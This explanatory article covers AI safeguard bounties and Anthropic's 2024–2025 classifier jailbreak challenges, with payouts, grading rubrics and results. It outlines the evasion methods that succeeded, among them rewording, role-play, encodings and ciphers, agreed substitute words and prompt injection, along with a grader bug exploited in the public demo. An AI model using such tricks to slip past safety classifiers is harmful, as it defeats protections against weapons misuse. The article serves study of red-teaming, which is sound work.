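# Bounties and prize challenges run by AI developers for breaking their own safeguards

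## What a safeguard bounty is

A safeguard bounty is an offer by an AI developer to pay outsiders who can get past the measures meant to stop its models from helping with dangerous tasks. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, separate systems that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on access. Google, which makes the Gemini models, published rules in October 2023 for rewarding reports of flaws in its AI products. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have since offered rewards for any method that gets their models to answer a set list of dangerous questions, most recently about biology. In 2026 the reward reached $35,000 at Anthropic and $50,000 at OpenAI.

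It is still unclear how strongly an unclaimed reward indicates that a safeguard is strong, and whether these programs' terms are good for testers. Both questions depend on how closely a model's misbehavior resembles the software bugs that companies invented bounties for.

### How an ordinary bug bounty works

Companies have paid strangers for software flaws for decades; Netscape opened a program in 1995 for the test version of its browser. A company that runs such a program, called a bug bounty, publishes a scope, which lists the sites, products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Most programs add a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within the rules. Suppose a researcher notices that changing a number in an online shop's web address brings up another customer's order. If the shop runs a bug bounty, she checks that the flaw is in scope and sends in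 a report with the steps to reproduce it.

The report then goes through triage, which means checking it, judging its severity, and deciding what to fix and what to pay. Salesforce's *Explore Bug Bounty Structure* describes triage as a standard way to assess whether a submission is a reproducible security flaw. Many companies leave the first pass to a platform such as HackerOne, whose staff validate each report and remove duplicates and reports that do not apply, as one of its analysts explains in *The View from the Other Side*. The company then takes over. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a page in the software firm's public handbook, employees review the platform's validation, ask whether the supposed flaw is actually a feature, score it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (a standard scale from 0 to 10), and open an engineering ticket with a due date.

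Developers usually pay more for more severe flaws, and as a rule they pay only for the first valid report of each. OpenAI's ordinary security bounty, which covers software flaws but not jailbreaks, now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

The last practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps a flaw private while the company fixes it, then publishes, often on a deadline that gives the company a reason to hurry. Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters, publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw, fixed or not, and will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other people's software, is also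 shortening its window, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). These deadlines apply to the companies that receive Anthropic's reports, and generally not to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

Suppose a developer decides that its model must never teach anyone to bake bread, and trains it to decline plain requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user might ask for a story about a baker, and the baker might mention the oven temperature. This is a narrow jailbreak because it produces one answer and depends on that particular question and story. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets usable answers to questions about flour, kneading, rising and baking.

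Each program sets its own test for a universal jailbreak, so passing one is not quite the same achievement as passing another. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024) counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions on biology and chemistry and asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer them all from a clean chat without setting off moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five questions. Developers must also decide what counts as an answer. Some use rubric grading, in which they list the details a harmful answer would contain, much as a bread recipe would contain the ratio of flour to water and the rising time, and count how many the model provided.

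"Universal" is also used in another sense. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, uses it for flaws that affect many developers' systems at the same time. A jailbreak that unlocks every bread question on one model but fails on all others would not be universal in this sense.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. In the bread case, an input classifier would read the request, and an output classifier would read the reply and cut it off when the baker began to talk about yeast. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples that a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives an example in which recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. A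 classifier that blocks a harmless request, such as a question about toast, has produced a false positive. A developer could stop all bread jailbreaks by blocking every conversation about food, so a claim that a classifier is hard to beat means little unless one knows what else it blocks.

### What changes when the flaw is in a model's behavior

A flaw in an online shop may show another customer's order every time, but a model may give a forbidden answer on one run and refuse on the next because its output involves chance. Bounty programs therefore have to treat reproducibility as a matter of degree. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers problems such as planted text that hijacks an AI agent, accepts behavior that recurs at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The system being tested is also harder to identify.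 Longpre and colleagues point out that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes and reaches people through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, while most reporting systems collect only the model's name.

Fixing a jailbreak is different from fixing a software bug because the developer can't simply correct a faulty line in the model. Instead, the developer retrains the model or its classifiers on examples of the attack and hopes that this also protects against variations. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of this approach. The company took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attempts to break its classifiers and split them in two by date. It had language models write variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on the result, and tested it against the later half. The share of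 attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into production could take days.

That is a large improvement but only a partial fix. About one attack in 190 still got through, and the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves of the data came from the same red-teaming, so the result is better evidence about later versions of familiar attacks than about new kinds. Anthropic expects some attacks to get around such measures entirely.

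These differences help explain why a developer may not want jailbreaks in its public program. OpenAI's safety bounty rewards bug fixes with discrete steps, not "general product improvements" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*), and leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns. Google (2023) also put jailbreaks in a user's own session out of scope. The usual severity scores fit jailbreaks poorly too, and Anthropic has created its own scale for those that unlock hacking help.

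Disclosure also works differently than in ordinary bug bounties. Once a shop has fixed a flaw in its website, describing the flaw publicly harms nobody, but a partly fixed jailbreak may still work occasionally, or work on a competitor's model. Developers have responded by keeping jailbreaks secret. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may not publish even a resolved jailbreak without the company's consent. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not pass them on to other groups by default, so someone whose discovery affects several companies has to tell each of them. Ordinary disclosure would partly solve this problem.

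### Why developers care most about universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report assumes that someone without expertise would need sustained guidance to build a CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), with dozens of queries over weeks or months. An attacker who had to invent a new jailbreak for every question would therefore get little help from the model. But a single method that worked across the whole subject, without making the model's answers vaguer or less accurate, would give the attacker something close to an expert adviser. The danger is greater if the method is public, because the attacker then needs no skill at jailbreaking. Anthropic says such methods were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use" when it first committed to stopping them.

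The argument depends on the assumption about time. Anthropic concedes that a novice might extract a good plan in a short session and carry it out alone. It says it has no confident view of how likely this is, excludes the case from its main analysis for now, and acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. If those cases matter, a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks targets the wrong jailbreaks.

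Anthropic's 2024 announcement named both cybersecurity and CBRN as critical domains, but the reasoning applies less well to cybersecurity, because an intruder may need only one working piece of attack code. The severity scale that accompanied Anthropic's cyber bounty of July 2026 reflects this to some extent. According to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, breadth is one measure, alongside how easily others could discover the jailbreak or build it into a tool.

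### Four ways to buy an attack

A public bounty is open to anyone and pays for each valid report. It reaches people the developer would not have thought to invite, and it gives a user who stumbles on a flaw some reason to report it instead of posting it on social media. The drawback is that the developer has to sort valid reports from invalid ones. According to estimates from the 2010s, at least half of the reports sent through HackerOne were invalid.

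In an invitation-only bounty, the developer picks testers from applicants, usually binds them to secrecy, and can show them things the public has not seen. Anthropic gave invited testers access to safeguards it had not yet deployed in 2024, and again in the round announced in its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). It said it limited the program to invited testers so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. Secrecy is probably another reason, since a list of the questions a weapon builder would need to ask is itself worth hiding. The developer accepts a small group of testers in the hope of getting skilled, persistent work on one target while there is still time to change the design.

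A prize challenge has fixed tasks, dates and prizes. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get a Claude model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout so that everyone attacked the same system. From a challenge like this, the developer gets many attacks to train on and something closer to a measurement, including how many people tried, for how long, and how far they got. The challenge differs from real use, where the company could watch for repeated attempts and update its defenses while attacks were under way.

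Hired contractors do red teaming, which means attacking a system at its owner's request to find its weaknesses. They are paid whether or not they break anything, so the developer can assign them unglamorous parts of the system, share confidential details with them, and expect them to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Anthropic credits two companies, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, and a government body, the UK AI Safety Institute, with red teaming prototypes of its classifiers.

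Companies do not always name their programs according to these descriptions. OpenAI called its GPT-5 program a bug bounty, but it was in substance a closed prize contest. It admitted only vetted applicants and offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to clear all ten questions with several prompts.

### How safety policies came to rely on outside attackers

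In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which Google's 2023 reward rules and Anthropic's 2024 bounty announcement both cite. Anthropic then built this sort of testing into the conditions for releasing a model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing and deploying more capable systems, included a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to models for which Anthropic could not rule this out.

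The ASL-3 deployment standard required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" such abilities, and set seven criteria for this, from threat modeling to the treatment of trusted users. One criterion required red teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and said explicitly that it did not promise complete protection.

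Anthropic used the bounty in several ways to argue that it met the standard. Past rounds provided evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. The standing program was meant to alert Anthropic to new ones early enough to fix them. Partly on that basis, Anthropic predicted in its 2025 report that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. The prediction depends on people reporting what they find, and Anthropic committed to watching for signs that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere than its bounty paid.

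Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its bounty page, dated 16 March 2026, still lists finding universal jailbreaks in systems with ASL-3 protections as the program's first aim. That summer, OpenAI made its GPT-5.5 bounty ongoing and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

| Start | Developer | Target | Top reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Google | Flaws in AI products, such as hijacked tools; no jailbreaks | Varies with severity and target | Open |
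| Aug 2024 | Anthropic | Prototype classifiers | $15,000 | Invited |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet; eight chemical weapons questions | $20,000 | Open, one week |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Invited |
| May 2025, ongoing | Anthropic | Classifiers on deployed models, from Claude Opus 4 | $35,000 (by March 2026) | By application |
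| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5; ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | Invited |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | Hijacked agents and other abuse; no jailbreaks | — | Open |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5; five biology questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | Invited |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Jailbreaks that unlock hacking help | Severity scale | Listed on HackerOne |
| Jul 2026, ongoing | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and later models; biology | $50,000 | By application |

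## Anthropic's 2024 bounty on a prototype classifier system

By August 2024, Anthropic was already paying invited researchers through HackerOne for reports of safety problems in its released models. That month it invited applications to attack a new, unreleased system of safety classifiers. The call named cybersecurity as well as CBRN weapons, but the test that followed covered only CBRN. No participant found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported this in a January 2025 paper, alongside figures for a revised system that refused far fewer harmless requests. However, the participants had attacked only the prototype, which refused too many requests to be a usable product.

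### Building the classifiers

The "constitution" in Constitutional Classifiers is the written list of allowed and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals and allows high-school chemistry. To cover a new danger, the company edits the list and generates new training data, without having to collect real examples of misuse.

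A language model without refusal training, which Anthropic calls a helpful-only model, wrote requests for each category on the list, then wrote harmful and harmless replies to them. A second step removed any refusals. Anthropic created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and balanced these with harmless questions about dangerous subjects. The new attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training data. Ordinary harmless conversations came from contractors, not from Claude's users.

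The list of allowed content proved very important. Anthropic sets a classifier's blocking threshold according to how many harmless requests it is willing to block by mistake, so a classifier that recognizes harmless requests well can be stricter with the rest. In a test on the later, chemical-weapons version, adding examples from the allowed list improved robustness by more than 40%.

The input and output classifiers are both language models that Anthropic trained further for this one task. The output classifier has the harder job, because Claude's reply appears on the user's screen as the model produces it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier has to estimate whether the finished reply will be harmful. Anthropic trained it to minimize this quantity:

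$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is a reply of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The sum adds a penalty at each position $T'$ for the gap between the classifier's estimate at that point and $y$, which trains the classifier to recognize a harmful reply early. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token, and it helps keep the classifier close to the language model it started as.

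The reply stops at the first token where the estimate passes a threshold, so the highest estimate determines whether a reply is stopped. Training directly on the highest estimate gave better results but could be unstable, because only one token in each reply then supplies a correction. Anthropic therefore began by training on the estimate at every token and gradually shifted to the highest one over the first three quarters of the run.

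When a reply is stopped midway, the user still sees the first part. Anthropic tested the revised chemical-weapons classifiers on 10,000 synthetic attacks and found that in 1.17% of them the user would have seen something harmful before the reply stopped.

The output classifier can stop many familiar jailbreaks regardless of the trick used in the prompt, because the dangerous content has to appear in the reply. It may miss a reply written in code, but Anthropic trained the input classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model or to disguise the reply in other ways. Yuekang Li, who studies jailbreaks at the University of New South Wales, still thought that users could get past such a filter with encrypted text if the model was clever enough to follow it. His comment appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025),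 a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article.

### The participants and their task

About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus scored their written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 applicants with high scores. They included professors, contractors who test language models, and newcomers, though most had some experience with jailbreaks. Anthropic counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

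Participants tried to jailbreak the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the prototype classifiers protecting it. They received a description of how the system worked and ten forbidden CBRN questions, chosen so that the answers would not themselves be hazardous. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. For most of the program, it told participants which of their answers had passed and let them revise and resubmit once. It paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys.

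Anthropic used those surveys to estimate how long people had worked. It divided its usage logs into equal time slots, counted each slot in which a participant sent a query, and adjusted the slot length until the totals matched the hours that 69 participants reported. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours", which reflects the low end of that interval, but participants may have overstated their hours, which would make all of these numbers too high.

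On the central estimate, each active participant spent about 26 hours over two months, a serious effort for a bounty but far less than a determined group could spend. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work at Anthropic, did not claim that the system was unbreakable. He put the question to SecurityInfoWatch's original reporter as "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?"

### Grading the answers

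Anthropic graded the answers against rubrics, each built from what a model would have said without safeguards. In the bread example, the developer could use such a rubric to check whether a jailbroken model had really explained how to bake a loaf.

The developer first asks a helpful-only model the question five times. A language model then lists the specific details in each reply by topic. Another pass merges the five lists into one rubric, dropping most topics that came up in only one or two replies. A typical reply contains 8 to 18 topics.

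Anthropic found that the helpful-only model's replies usually covered about two thirds of the topics in the merged rubric, and it used this average as the standard of comparison. If the bread rubric had 12 topics and the model's replies covered 8 on average, a participant's answer would need to cover 4 to count as "half as detailed". An answer could therefore pass by covering about a third of the rubric.

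When a participant submitted an answer in code or in another language, a model first translated it into plain English. HackerOne's staff then had Claude count the topics. Participants also had to supply their message IDs. If a report passed on at least two questions, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges and regraded them.

In Anthropic's later automated tests, a model read the original question, the answer and the topic count, then decided whether the answer addressed the question. Anthropic says that separating this judgment from the counting reduced the number of harmless answers that the graders marked as harmful. The bounty did not include this step, so an answer could earn points for mentioning the right details while explaining something else. Anthropic kept the threshold of half the details when it tested the next generation of classifiers, but used eight questions instead of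 ten.

To earn the full reward, a participant had to pass all ten questions with one jailbreak. This is slightly stricter than Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires a method to work on "the vast majority" of questions in a subject.

### The partial successes

Participants sent in 113 reports. Anthropic excluded 28 that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by a newer version, and analyzed the remaining 85. None of these passed all ten questions at the half-detail threshold, but nine passed more than six.

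Anthropic also applied a stricter standard, which required an answer to be about as detailed as the helpful-only model's. No single report met it on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six when Anthropic pooled each person's reports. SecurityInfoWatch's statement that nobody got Claude to answer more than five questions is based on this standard. Several people got answers to more than five questions under the looser standard that Anthropic used to award payments.

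The stricter results probably understate what the participants could have done. They were paid for an answer once it reached half the detail and learned only whether it had passed, so they had no reason to aim for more detail and no direct way to tell whether they had achieved it. Anthropic acknowledges that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

The choice of questions also made a large difference. At the half-detail mark, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. A full win required answers to all ten questions, so one very hard question could prevent it. Anthropic advises anyone repeating the exercise to choose questions that a real attacker would need answered.

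One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a bug in the software around the classifiers, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, and did not count it as a defeat for the classifiers. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed, and 128 tokens is enough for a short paragraph. The bounty's result therefore applies to the classifiers only when the software around them works properly.

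### What worked best

In the highest-scoring reports, participants mostly reworded forbidden questions until they sounded ordinary or asked for very long answers, which earned rubric points through their length. Participants also tried role-play, gradual escalation over a conversation, encodings, and splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking parts, and some used other language models to help. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers.

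Anthropic concludes that participants mainly beat the grading system rather than the safeguards. Its staff found that many high-scoring answers contained the expected terms but not the specific steps the forbidden question asked for. Similarly, someone who wanted to make bread but asked about "the processing of grain products" might get a long essay on milling that mentions flour, water and temperatures but doesn't teach a beginner to bake a loaf.

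This explanation is plausible, especially since the bounty's grader had no step for checking whether an answer addressed the question. But it rests on Anthropic's own reading of the answers, and it holds best for novices, because someone who already knew the field might be able to adapt a general answer to the specific case. Anthropic also says its rubrics did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from usable instructions and could err in either direction.

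A later experiment gives a better idea of how much the classifiers contributed. Anthropic took a random tenth of the queries from the bounty and ran them against different versions of the system:

| System | Share of bounty queries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Claude with its normal refusal training | About 14% |
| Claude with the input classifier | 2% |
| Claude with both classifiers | 0.5% |

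The first row looks oddly low, because a helpful-only model should answer nearly anything. Anthropic attributes this to participants changing the meaning of their questions so much to avoid the classifiers that often no model would have given the forbidden answer. The input classifier provided most of the protection, and refusal training very little. The queries also came from people adapting to the prototype, so the experiment is probably weaker evidence of how the other versions would fare against people trying to beat them.

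Anthropic then used the bounty to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a real attacker. It assumes a project whose steps must all succeed. Each step has a 95% chance of success with full help from the AI model and a 50% chance with half-detailed help. The best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so Anthropic assumes that an attacker gets full help on 60% of steps and partial help on the other 40%. The average chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. For a 50-step project, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% without safeguards ($0.95^{50}$) to about two in a million with them ($0.77^{50}$). Anthropic simulates the process instead of multiplying averages, and gives a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

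Nearly all of that reduction comes from the number of steps. For a project with five steps, the same arithmetic gives a chance of success of about 27% with the classifiers and 77% without them, less than a threefold reduction. The model also assumes that an attacker cannot recover from a bad answer by asking again, though Anthropic notes that real novices probably could. Anthropic describes the exercise as illustrative, and the five-step case suggests that the larger figure calls for particular caution.

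### The 44% refusal rate

Anthropic had set up the prototype to favor robustness over convenience, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat website. Very little of that traffic can have involved weapons. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the bounty, told SecurityInfoWatch's original reporter that the system often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry. He was otherwise impressed, and said that tests on this scale were rare.

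The prototype refused almost half of users' requests, which is too many for a commercial chatbot, and these refusals probably helped it withstand attacks. A developer can make a classifier less strict by raising the score at which it blocks a conversation, but some attacks that scored just above the old threshold then get through. These are most likely to be attacks that resemble harmless questions, and rewording questions to sound harmless was one of the two most successful approaches in the bounty. A version that answered ordinary chemistry students' questions might well have let more participants succeed, but this remains uncertain because nobody in the bounty attacked a less strict version.

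The prototype also took a lot of computing power to run. Anthropic had built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected, so each conversation needed extra processing by models as large as the one answering.

### The revised versions

To reduce refusals and costs, Anthropic then built new classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku model, greatly expanded the list of allowed content, used more varied training data, and reset the blocking thresholds. The paper describes two versions, which forbid different content.

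| | Bounty prototype | Revised version, same rules as the bounty | Revised version, chemical weapons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | About 1.74% false positives | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Tested with | 183 active participants | Queries saved from the bounty | 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks |
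| Result | No universal jailbreak | Fewer successes than the prototype | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |

The 1.74% figure is the fair comparison with the prototype's 44%, because both systems followed the same rules, and it is about 25 times lower. This version also let through fewer of the saved bounty queries than the prototype did. Anthropic warns that this result may not be fully representative, because the participants had not been trying to beat this system.

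The figures in Anthropic's headline summary, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computing, are for the version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated automatically, some of them designed to get around classifiers. Against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

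The 86% is far higher than the 14% success rate against Claude in the replay of bounty queries, but the two sets of prompts had very different origins. For the synthetic test, Anthropic kept only prompts that got a harmful reply from a helpful-only model. It also set a lower threshold for success, counting an answer as harmful if it covered about a quarter of the detail in an unguarded reply and a model agreed that it addressed the question. Some of the prompts used techniques absent from the classifiers' training, and no single technique got answers to all ten of the test's questions. Still, unlike the people in the bounty, automatically generated attacks don't adapt when they fail.

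Anthropic found no statistically significant increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, however, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude had already refused. They blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic found that larger classifiers blocked harmless requests less often at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink as the underlying models improve.

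Anthropic estimated the 23.7% computing overhead by taking the average length of 1,000 real exchanges and using its own price list to calculate the cost of running them through the classifiers. The overhead fell much further in later versions. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1% and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries in a month of use.

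When the paper appeared, Anthropic's prototype had withstood attacks by bounty participants, but only the revised system would have been tolerable to customers. Anthropic had good reasons to think the revised system was about as strong, but it had tested this only with automated attacks and queries from the earlier bounty. In February 2025, it opened a version of the revised system to public attack.

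## Anthropic's public classifier challenge of February 2025

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited anyone to jailbreak it over the following week. The demonstration used a version of the revised classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Four winners got past the classifiers, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000, nearly twice what it had promised. Participants and outside researchers objected to the rules, the automatic grader and the company's refusal to share the data.

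### The week

The demo had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. To finish a level, a participant had to get a detailed answer from Claude and submit it for grading. The grader, also Claude, compared it with an unguarded model's answer, much as in the 2024 bounty. This time participants could keep submitting answers until one passed.

Anthropic offered no money at first. It asked people to report successful jailbreaks through a feedback form and to follow its disclosure policy. The company said it wanted to test the system under real-world conditions and gather data before adding classifiers to its products.

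On the first day, a fault in the interface let some people advance without jailbreaking anything, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. One of them was Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing methods that work on nearly every major model. Ten months later, on the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), he said that he had passed about four levels when the demo stopped showing him new questions. He resubmitted his old answer, and the grader kept accepting it until he reached the final message. He posted a recording, and Anthropic replied that it had fixed the bug and that its servers showed no winner. Pliny was then back at level one.

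On 5 February, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four days later Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that someone had passed all eight, after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of combined work by participants. He added in the post, which The Decoder (2025) reproduced, that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. The demo closed on 10 February. Three days later Anthropic reported four full passes, all on the sixth and seventh days.

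### The winners and their methods

| Winner | How they passed all eight levels | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Valen Tagliabue | First full pass, with several jailbreaks | $10,000 |
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | Universal jailbreak | $20,000 |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline-universal jailbreak | Part of an extra $25,000 |
| Andres Aldana | Several jailbreaks | Part of an extra $25,000 |

Anthropic added $25,000 that it had not promised, to recognize the effort of the two people who passed every level but won neither prize.

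Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was not universal. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and Senft-Grupp had to give Claude parts of the answer to the last one. The second limitation matters more for safety because an attacker who must already know part of the answer gets less help from the model.

Anthropic did not describe each winner's method, but it listed the most successful strategies in the demo: ciphers and other encodings, role-play, substituting harmless words for dangerous ones, and prompt injection (text written to override the model's instructions). By Anthropic's account, participants in the 2024 bounty had mostly succeeded by exploiting the grading. The encodings in the demo instead targeted the output classifier, as the jailbreak researcher Yuekang Li had predicted.

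Codes and substitute words could get past the output classifier because it read only Claude's replies. If a user and Claude agreed that "sand" meant yeast, for example, a reply about stirring sand into warm water would look harmless to that classifier. The input classifier was supposed to catch such agreements, but it evidently missed some.

After the contest, Anthropic corrected the faults in the grader and said it would use the results to improve the classifiers. Its next generation of classifiers, announced in January 2026, is much better equipped to catch the sand trick. A probe that needs little compute screens all traffic by reading Claude's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a stronger classifier reads both sides of the conversation, including the agreement and the reply that depends on it. Anthropic says that reading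 both sides makes the system better at recognizing jailbreak attempts.

### How hard the system was to beat

Anthropic's headline figures of 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats count only people who passed at least one question. Anthropic left out the rest to see how the system held up against people with jailbreaking experience. This also excluded any skilled person who got stuck on the first question, but it makes the classifiers look weaker than counting everyone would.

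| | Passed at least one question | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 339 | 13,960 |
| Chats | More than 300,000 | More than 800,000 |
| Hours | About 3,700 | More than 10,000 |
| Chats per full pass | About 75,000 | About 200,000 |
| Hours per full pass | About 925 | About 2,500 |

These totals are rough. The figures for the filtered group match those Leike gave the day before the demo closed, so Anthropic either did not update them or counted differently the second time.

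The last two rows divide the whole crowd's effort by four, so they are a poor measure of how long any winner worked. People in the filtered group spent about 11 hours each on average. Ismailov and Asanova could have spent at most 336 hours between them, since the week had only 168 hours, and they surely spent far fewer. At least one team therefore found a universal jailbreak with no more than a few days' work each. The crowd's 3,700 hours better indicate how rare such successes were.

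The length of the contest also affected the result. The classifiers withstood five days of attempts, and the first participant passed every level three or four days after Anthropic offered prizes. When Leike posted, with about a day left, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak. If the company had planned a six-day demo, it might have announced that nobody had found one.

At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers stopped the "overwhelming majority" of jailbreaks. The demo results fit that claim, since only 2.4% of users passed even one question, but most of the others barely tried, averaging about half an hour each. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, but said that those that got through would take far more effort to find. The demo could not test the claim about effort, because nobody attacked an unprotected model under the same rules for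 comparison.

Anthropic's claim that the revised system was about as robust as the 2024 prototype is harder to judge. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, and 3,700 hours on the revised system to find one. That looks like a decline, but a single success is very little evidence. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours against both systems, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be

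$$e^{-4720/3700} \approx 0.28.$$

The two results could easily have come from equally strong systems, but the systems could also have differed considerably in strength, since the demo had fewer questions, covered a single subject and gave faster feedback.

Anthropic argued that the demo was easier to beat than a real deployment, where an attacker has no grader and can check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is much slower and harder. In a real deployment, the company could also respond during an attack. The first point is stronger for novices than for trained chemists, who could spot many bad answers by reading them. The second depends on how quickly Anthropic would notice an attacker who had practiced elsewhere or spread the work over many accounts. In some ways the demo was harder than a real deployment, since participants had only a week and had to get the model to answer every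 question on a fixed list.

### The demand for plain English

Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* that the rules also required answers in plain English. They called this requirement "nonsense", arguing that an answer in any language or code the user can translate back is as harmful as the English version. They reported that their team passed the first two levels fairly quickly with a simple cipher, got plain-English answers, and then gave the challenge little more time. They took this early success as a sign that the classifiers were brittle.

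Their objection to the rule is sound. An attacker who receives a coded recipe can decode it with free software, or with a second AI model that hasn't been told what the text is for. Coded answers may contain more mistakes, which would make them somewhat less useful, but a developer could measure that loss instead of excluding the answers. Their claim about brittleness has much less support, since hundreds of people passed the first level and only four passed the last.

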